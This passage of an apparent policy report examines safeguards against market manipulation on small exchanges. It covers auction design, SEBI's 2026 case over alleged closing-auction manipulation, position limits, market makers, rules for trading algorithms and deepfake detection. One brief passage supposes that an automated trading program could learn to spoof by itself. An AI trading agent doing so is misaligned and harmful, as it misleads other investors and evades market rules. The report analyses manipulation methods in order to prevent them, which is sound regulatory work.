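In continuous trading, the exchange matches each order against whatever is waiting in the order book. An auction collects orders for a while and then trades them all at the single price at which the most shares change hands. In this invented example, the exchange caps the auction price at $103.

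| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer | Shares that trade | Shares that trade if someone adds a bid for 600 at $103 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $99 | 1,000 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| $100 | 800 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| $101 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |

The extra bid raises the price from $100 to $101. The new buyer pays $101 like everyone else, so bidding $103 mainly ensures that the order trades and doesn't show a willingness to overpay. If the bidder cancels in time, the price returns to $100, and anyone who acted on the higher indicative price has been misled.

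Some exchanges trade their least active shares only in auctions held a few times a day. In 2013 India introduced hourly auctions for shares it classed as illiquid. Pooling an hour's orders should raise C, because a manipulator faces all of them at once. However, nobody in an auction pays the bid-ask spread, which was the main cost of attacking stock A. On balance, auctions could either reduce or increase manipulation.

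The evidence on liquidity gives little support to periodic auctions. Muscarella and Piwowar (2001) studied shares that the Paris exchange moved between periodic auctions and continuous trading. Shares that moved to continuous trading became more liquid and rose in price, while those that moved to auctions did worse. Taiwan's small and medium-sized companies also benefited when continuous trading replaced frequent auctions. An exchange with few trades a day may still prefer auctions, because they need no market maker and are easy to supervise.

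A closing auction, which sets only the last price of the day, has a better record. The Paris exchange introduced one for its less liquid shares in 1996 and for its most active ones in 1998. Pagano and Schwartz (2003), in *A Closing Call's Impact on Market Quality at Euronext Paris*, found that trading costs fell and closing prices became more accurate, but they didn't measure manipulation directly.

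### India's closing auction and the trades of 13 August 2026

Before August 2026, the closing price of an Indian share was the volume-weighted average price of trades in the last half-hour. Large late trades could influence that average, according to TaxGuru's summary of a 2025 SEBI proposal. Index funds also complained that they couldn't trade at exactly the closing price. Outlook Business' *SEBI Proposes Close Auction Session in Equity Markets* reports that SEBI also wanted to bring India into line with the United States, Europe, Hong Kong and South Korea.

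SEBI's new closing auction started on 3 August 2026 for shares that have derivatives. Continuous trading stopped at 15:15, and the exchange spent five minutes calculating a reference price for each share. From 15:20, traders could enter orders within 3 per cent of that price. SEBI's *Introduction of Closing Auction Session (CAS) in the Equity Cash Segment* (2026) barred iceberg orders, which show only part of their size. The auction closed at a random moment between 15:28 and 15:30, which is meant to make false orders risky, because a trader who waits too long to cancel will have to trade.

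The auction's design created an opening for manipulation. Index options expiring that day paid out on the auction's closing index and kept trading while the auction was running. FIA (2025), a trade body for derivatives firms, had asked in September 2025 whether this would happen. On 12 August, SEBI's chairman said the regulator had seen no manipulation in the auction, according to VCCircle's *SEBI sees no manipulation in stock closing auction, chief says* (2026). The disputed trades took place the next day, when options on the Sensex, an index of 30 large companies, expired on the Mumbai exchange BSE.

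Metropolitan Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI Ex-Parte Interim Order in the matter of manipulative trades during CAS* (2026) reproduces the order of 19 August against two firms. One was Copthall Mauritius Investment, a unit of the US bank JPMorgan Chase. The other was an Indian broker, Mansi Share and Stock Broking. SEBI doesn't allege that they worked together, and their options positions gained from opposite moves. It describes these events:

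| Time | Orders in the auction | Indicative Sensex |
|---|---|---|
| 15:20:42 | Copthall bids ₹66.58 crore for all 30 shares, about 3 per cent above the reference prices | Rises 362 points in two seconds |
| 15:21:03–15:24:59 | Mansi offers 1.265 million shares in eight companies, more than half of them roughly 2.5 to 3 per cent below the reference prices | Falls to 77,708 by 15:24:07 |
| 15:24:08–15:24:20 | Copthall bids another ₹126.59 crore | Rises 133 points |
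| 15:26:02–15:26:05 | Mansi cancels all of those offers | Rises 233 points |
| 15:26:14 | Copthall bids another ₹98.12 crore | Rises 66 points |
| 15:26:21 | Copthall cancels its last set of bids | |

The Sensex closed at 78,080. SEBI estimates that it would otherwise have closed at about 77,840, based on the change in the Nifty, the rival exchange's index.

Copthall held calls and had sold the same number of puts at the same strikes, a position that pays like owning the index. It covered 123,400 units, so each index point was worth ₹123,400 and the extra 240 points added ₹29.6 million, about $311,000. SEBI puts the cost of moving the price at ₹5.7 million, about a fifth of the gain.

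Mansi's alleged method was closer to spoofing. SEBI alleges that Mansi, which owned puts, used false offers to push the indicative index down, sold the puts for ₹71.6 lakh during those five minutes and then cancelled the offers. The random close didn't deter it, because it cancelled the offers two minutes before the earliest possible closing time.

The 30 companies are among India's largest, but the auction on BSE was thin. Purchases of Sensex shares in it totalled about ₹221 crore, and Copthall made 87 per cent of them. On the same day, Copthall bought nearly five times as much on the National Stock Exchange, where most trading in these companies takes place. A heavily traded share can therefore be thinly traded at a particular place and time, and the Sensex options depended on the price set in the BSE auction.

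### What the two firms could answer

SEBI's case has weak points. Deepak Shenoy, who runs an Indian fund management firm, questioned whether bids at the highest permitted price are evidence of manipulation on their own, according to Business Today's *CAS manipulation case* (2026). As the auction example shows, an ordinary buyer who wants to be sure of trading might bid the maximum. SEBI accepts that one high bid does not prove manipulation, and relies on the size, repetition and timing of the bids together with the options position.

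Copthall might also have bought for an innocent reason, to keep its index exposure after its options expired. Those options gave it exposure to about ₹960 crore of the index, and it bought ₹1,192 crore more in shares than it sold on the two exchanges that day. That reason doesn't explain why it cancelled ₹98 crore of bids seven seconds after placing them. Copthall is expected to argue that any breach was technical (Business Standard, *JPMorgan India unit to argue that any regulatory breach was technical*, 2026).

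SEBI's calculations of Mansi's and Copthall's gains are inconsistent. SEBI counts the full ₹71.6 lakh as Mansi's wrongful gain because the puts would have expired worthless with the index at 78,080. But SEBI also says that Copthall artificially produced that closing level. At 77,840, the level SEBI considers fair, the puts Mansi sold would have paid about ₹96.5 lakh, so Mansi would have done better by keeping them. Mansi may still have broken the law, since Indian law forbids orders a trader doesn't intend to complete, but the size of its gain is doubtful.

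Both firms deposited the money in August, and SEBI let them trade again while it continues to investigate, according to Business Standard's *India lifts ban on JPMorgan Chase & Co unit in index manipulation* (2026). Under the order, the deposit doesn't lift the ban on taking part in the auction. SEBI doesn't mention AI in the order.

### Repairing the auction

SEBI (2026) announced a review on 3 September, one month after the launch. According to The Pioneer's *SEBI proposes changes to expiry-day settlement price methodology* (2026), its consultation paper proposed settling expiring derivatives either by returning to the average price of the last half-hour of normal trading or by blending that average with the auction price, weighting each by the value traded. SEBI chose the first option on 15 October. VCCircle's *SEBI to partly reverse derivative settlement rules after pushback* (2026) had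 reported that this would last for at least a year.

An average is harder to move than a single price. Suppose trading is even over the half-hour and someone pushes a share up by 0.3 per cent for the last three minutes. The average rises by only 0.03 per cent. To raise it by the full 0.3 per cent, the manipulator must hold the price up for the whole half-hour. Manipulation is still possible. SEBI alleges that Jane Street pushed the index late in the day under the old averaging system. But the alleged scheme involved ₹2,800 crore of sales in the last hour of one day, compared with ₹191 crore of purchases in Copthall's case.

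From 7 December 2026 the auction is due to run from 15:30 to 15:40, according to IANS's *SEBI revises closing auction timings, retains 30-minute VWAP for expiry-day settlement* (2026). Expiring index derivatives will stop trading at 15:30. Together with the averaging rule, this removes both alleged sources of gain from index options, because nobody will be able to sell an expiring option during the auction or profit from a settlement price set in it. Options on single shares will trade until 15:45 even on the day they expire, but they will also settle on the half-hour average. Traders will also be unable to cancel market orders, which accept any price, after 15:36, though this wouldn't have affected the disputed orders because they carried price limits.

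SEBI also considered hiding the indicative index, which had misled some traders. Most commenters said sophisticated firms could calculate the index themselves, so hiding it would leave only small investors without it. SEBI reportedly agreed. The changes may also bring traders back on expiry days, according to analysts in Business Standard's *Sebi's CAS changes may revive participation on expiry days* (2026). That would make prices harder to move but could raise small traders' losses.

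A small exchange could run a closing auction with existing software, and evidence from Paris suggests that this would benefit the exchange's less liquid shares. But no contract should settle on the auction price until many independent traders take part in the auction.

### Limits on derivatives positions

A position limit caps G by restricting how much a trader can hold in the contract that profits from a distorted price. Since May 2025, SEBI has measured clients' index options by futures equivalent (*Review of existing position limits for Trading Members in Equity Derivatives Segment*), which is much like the cash equivalent in the Jane Street case. The older measure, face value, treats an option that will almost certainly expire worthless the same as one that moves with the index. Since October 2025, a trader's net exposure during the day may not exceed ₹5,000 crore.

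That limit is about a ninth of Jane Street's peak exposure on 17 January 2024. If the firm's purchases that morning raised the index by about 0.5 per cent, as the square-root law suggests, a position at the limit would have gained ₹25 crore, less than half of what the firm lost on shares and futures. The limit therefore makes such schemes much smaller, but they could still be profitable. Buying an eighth as much would move the index about a third as far, gaining about ₹9 crore on the position and losing about ₹3 crore on shares and futures.

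Copthall's exposure of about ₹960 crore was far below the limit, so the limit didn't restrict its trades. A cap that suits the most liquid hours of the day is too high for a ten-minute auction on a secondary exchange. Limits should reflect the amount of trading that determines the settlement price, not the size of the derivatives market.

SEBI also wants to reduce the bursts of speculation on expiry days described in its *Consultation Paper on Measures to strengthen index derivatives framework*, so it now allows each exchange to offer weekly options on only one index. A small exchange can limit such speculation more cheaply by not listing derivatives on thin shares at all, but it can't stop dealers elsewhere from writing private contracts on them. South Africa's regulator faces this problem with contracts for difference.

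### More shares to trade and paid market makers

A minimum free float rule requires a company's owners to let outsiders hold a certain proportion of its shares. This makes it harder for one group to control the supply, as the manipulators of China Venture Capital did. When the Hong Kong government bought large amounts of the city's leading shares in 1998, it reduced their free float, and Chan, Chan and Fong (2004) found that the shares became less liquid.

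A larger float doesn't always reduce the manipulator's profit. Promoters profit most from moderately liquid shares, so a rule that makes tiny stocks somewhat more liquid could make them more profitable to manipulate. Compliance is also hard to check, since the problem in Indonesia was friends of the owners posing as outside investors. Some companies may respond by not listing.

Some exchanges let a company pay a firm to quote prices in its shares all day. This raises C by adding waiting orders, and market makers also made spoofing less effective in the simulations. Two studies of the Paris exchange and its successor, Euronext, found benefits for small companies. Venkataraman and Waisburd (2007) found that market quality improved after less actively traded companies hired a market maker, and that their share prices rose by about 5 per cent around that time. Menkveld and Wang (2013) studied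 74 small companies and found that liquidity increased, the risk of it drying up fell, and share prices rose by 3.5 per cent on average.

Companies chose to take part, so those that expected to gain most may have signed up first. Neither study measured manipulation. India requires market makers for newly listed companies on its small-firm platforms, where the family in the tips case allegedly did most of its trading. A market maker there evidently doesn't stop a promoter from bringing in buyers. Where brokers themselves manipulate the market, as in Karachi, paying one to quote prices could make matters worse.

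Hiring a market maker costs more relative to turnover when a share trades less. If a market maker charges $15,000 a year, the fee is 0.03 per cent of turnover for a share that trades $200,000 a day and 1.2 per cent for one that trades $5,000 a day. Cheaper automated quoting may make market makers affordable for more companies, though nobody has shown this for the smallest exchanges.

### Rules for trading algorithms

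Rules for algorithms mostly raise p, by making orders traceable, and limit how much damage a program can do before someone stops it. The three systems below differ mainly in whom they cover. India's covers private investors. SEBI set it out in February 2025, and it applied to all brokers from April 2026. China's took effect in October 2024, with detailed exchange rules from July 2025. The European Union's has applied since 2018.

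| | India, private investors | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Programs sending more than 10 orders a second, and those that providers sell | All programmatic traders report before they start, including their funding and type of strategy | Investment firms notify their regulator and the exchange |
| Order tagging | An identifier from the exchange on each order | Links orders to reported accounts | A flag on each algorithmic order, and the algorithm's code in the records |
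| Order limits | Registration above the threshold | Extra duties from 300 orders and cancellations a second or 20,000 a day | Firms' own limits on price, size and number of messages, and exchange limits on orders per trade |
| Emergency shut-off | The exchange can block one identifier | Exchanges can restrict accounts that trade abnormally | The firm must be able to cancel all its orders at once |

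India also distinguishes trading programs whose logic the customer can see from those whose logic is hidden. Anyone who sells the hidden kind must register as a research analyst and keep a report on each program. A language-model agent that picks shares seems to belong in this class, because even its developer can't fully state its rules.

No one has tested whether these rules reduce manipulation. The closest evidence is about a side effect. In 2012 the Milan exchange began charging traders who placed many orders for each trade, and Friederich and Payne (2015), in *Order-to-Trade Ratios and Market Liquidity*, found that the market became less liquid. A badly chosen limit could drive away the two or three automated market makers that a small exchange depends on. China's threshold for high-frequency trading is too high to matter for a share that trades 30 times a day, where ten false orders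 could be enough to mislead other traders.

Order tagging has a stronger technical case. Byrd cites work by Leangarun and colleagues in which a neural network given only completed trades could detect a pump-and-dump but not spoofing. Detecting spoofing requires a sequence of orders and cancellations from the same trader. Byrd also notes that US guidance on spoofing excludes merely reckless trading, so a firm whose program learned to spoof on its own might not have broken that rule. A duty to test and control programs avoids this gap.

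The National Stock Exchange (NSE) normally rejects market orders from algorithms but decided to accept them in the closing auction without penalty. The auction's price band limits the harm such an order can do, but the exception applies at the time of day when trading is thinnest.

A small exchange could not read hundreds of strategy descriptions, so a register of them would be useless. The exchange could instead require its brokers to tag automated orders, cap how many each client sends and keep a switch that cancels them. The brokers would bear most of the cost and might pass it on to clients.

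### Company announcements and warnings

Safeguards on information make investors harder to deceive, which raises D, and reduce the money that followers bring. The cheapest is a single official place for company news. In Britain, the man who invented a takeover of Touchstone Exploration needed people to believe forged documents. Such forgeries work less well where investors and brokers know that a takeover is real only if it appears on the exchange's website.

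The exchange's news feed could also protect trading agents from false reports that cite an invented source. A broker could let agents act on news about small companies only when it comes from that feed.

India requires its 250 largest listed companies to confirm or deny a press report within 24 hours if it has materially moved their share price. These are the companies that analysts and journalists already check. Extending the rule to thousands of small companies would be expensive, but an exchange with 50 companies could apply it to all of them.

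Public warnings are the safeguard with the best evidence. In Germany, they reduced purchases of promoted shares, mainly among ordinary investors. In the Canadian experiment, warning labels cut the money people put into AI-enhanced scams by 31 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a lesson on warning signs. Those labels were always correct, though, and real ones wouldn't always be. A regulator also has to notice the promotion and publish the warning before the promoter has finished selling.

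Investors can also check whether a broker is genuine. India's regulator runs a tool, SEBI Check, that verifies the payment details of registered firms. IOSCO, the international body of market regulators, publishes a shared list of warnings from many countries. Both mainly protect against investment fraud and don't help much against a pump-and-dump, in which the victim buys a real share through a real broker.

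### Duties for platforms

Several countries make platforms check who is paying for a financial advertisement. Since March 2025, SEBI has asked the firms it regulates to register their contact details so that Google and Meta can verify them before running their advertisements. Taiwan made verification a legal requirement in 2024. In December 2025, Reuters reported from Meta's internal documents that scam advertisements then fell steeply in Taiwan, but that many of the blocked advertisements were shown to users in other countries instead. If this pattern is general, a rule in a large market could increase fraudulent advertisements in a small market without one.

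These checks cover only paid advertising. The Indian tips ring used WhatsApp groups and Telegram channels, and Germany's promoters sent messages directly.

Takedown duties matter most for slow schemes. In February 2026 India gave platforms three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content after an official order. The US stock index recovered from the fake Pentagon image in minutes, so a three-hour limit would have made no difference. Such a limit could help a lot against a promotion that lasts weeks, provided someone at the regulator files the order. Large platforms may also respond more slowly to a regulator whose country brings them little revenue.

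Labels on AI-made material are a weaker tool. China has required visible labels and hidden marks in such material since September 2025. A provenance mark is a cryptographically signed record of how a file was made, so later changes can be detected. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with such a mark to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers it was not real. A manipulator can also use a model that adds no mark.

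Even a perfect system for labelling AI-written text would not show whether a claim is true, since an honest company may use a language model to write its announcement and a liar may write a rumour by hand. Labelling some items can also make the others more believable. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found that warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines without a warning. Provenance marks are more useful when companies use them to sign their own announcements.

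### Detecting fakes in less-resourced languages

Detection software is weakest where small markets need it. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on fakes that had circulated on 88 websites in 52 languages. Compared with earlier academic tests, freely available detectors' scores for ranking fakes above genuine items fell by 50 per cent for video, 48 per cent for audio and 45 per cent for images. Commercial detectors did better but were still less accurate than human specialists.

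The drop reflects newer fakes and poorer recordings as well as language. In *Are Audio DeepFake Detection Models Polyglots?*, Marek, Kawa and Syga (2024) isolated the effect of language on detecting fake voice recordings. Most detectors are trained on English, and their accuracy varied considerably in other languages. Training on examples in the target language helped, but a market whose language has few recorded fakes has little material for such training.

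Software that tries to identify AI-written text has a different fault. Liang and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on English essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors wrongly classed 61 per cent of the essays as machine-written. An exchange that screened company notices with such software would delay many honest ones.

Calling a company to check a suspected fake video of its chief executive is quicker and more reliable than running a detector, and it works in any language. Detectors could still help a large platform sort millions of uploads, which are too many to check by phone.

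### An order of priority for an exchange with few staff

The ranking below is a judgement that weighs each safeguard's tested effects against its cost. It assumes an exchange with perhaps 50 listed companies and two surveillance staff.

| Rank | Measure | Tested effect | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public warnings about promoted shares, repeated in brokers' apps | Fewer purchases in Germany, less money in scams in a Canadian experiment | Whether two people can spot promotions early enough |
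| 2 | One official channel for company news, with a halt by hand until the company answers | US pauses help prices adjust but raise volatility | Whether companies answer honestly |
| 3 | No derivatives on thin shares, and settlement on average prices | None | That removing the gain removes the motive |
| 4 | Market makers that companies pay | More liquidity for small companies in Paris | Whether manipulation falls |
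| 5 | A closing auction | Lower trading costs and better closing prices in Paris | Whether enough traders take part |
| 6 | Broker-level tags, order caps and shut-off | None on manipulation | Whether brokers apply them |
| 7 | Daily price limits | Mixed, with exploitation by large traders in China | How wide to set them |
| 8 | A register of algorithms, and deepfake detectors | Detectors lose accuracy on real fakes | Whether anyone has time to use them |

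The third measure has not been tested directly, but it ranks high because it is almost free and the reasoning behind it is simple. A manipulator who can't profit from a linked contract must find buyers for the shares. An exchange without derivatives already has this protection.

Price limits are popular but rank low among these safeguards, though the case for them is stronger where hoaxes are the main danger. An exchange that already has them should probably widen the upper limit before abolishing it, since shareholders have come to rely on the lower limit. It should also avoid publishing lists of shares that have hit the limit, because they draw attention to shares that promoters have pushed up.

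Several of these measures work better together. A warning is possible only once someone has noticed the promotion, which is easier if brokers tag automated orders, and a halt works better if the company has an official channel for responding. Neighbouring exchanges could share trading software, an announcement feed and a surveillance team to spread the fixed costs that burden the smallest exchanges most.
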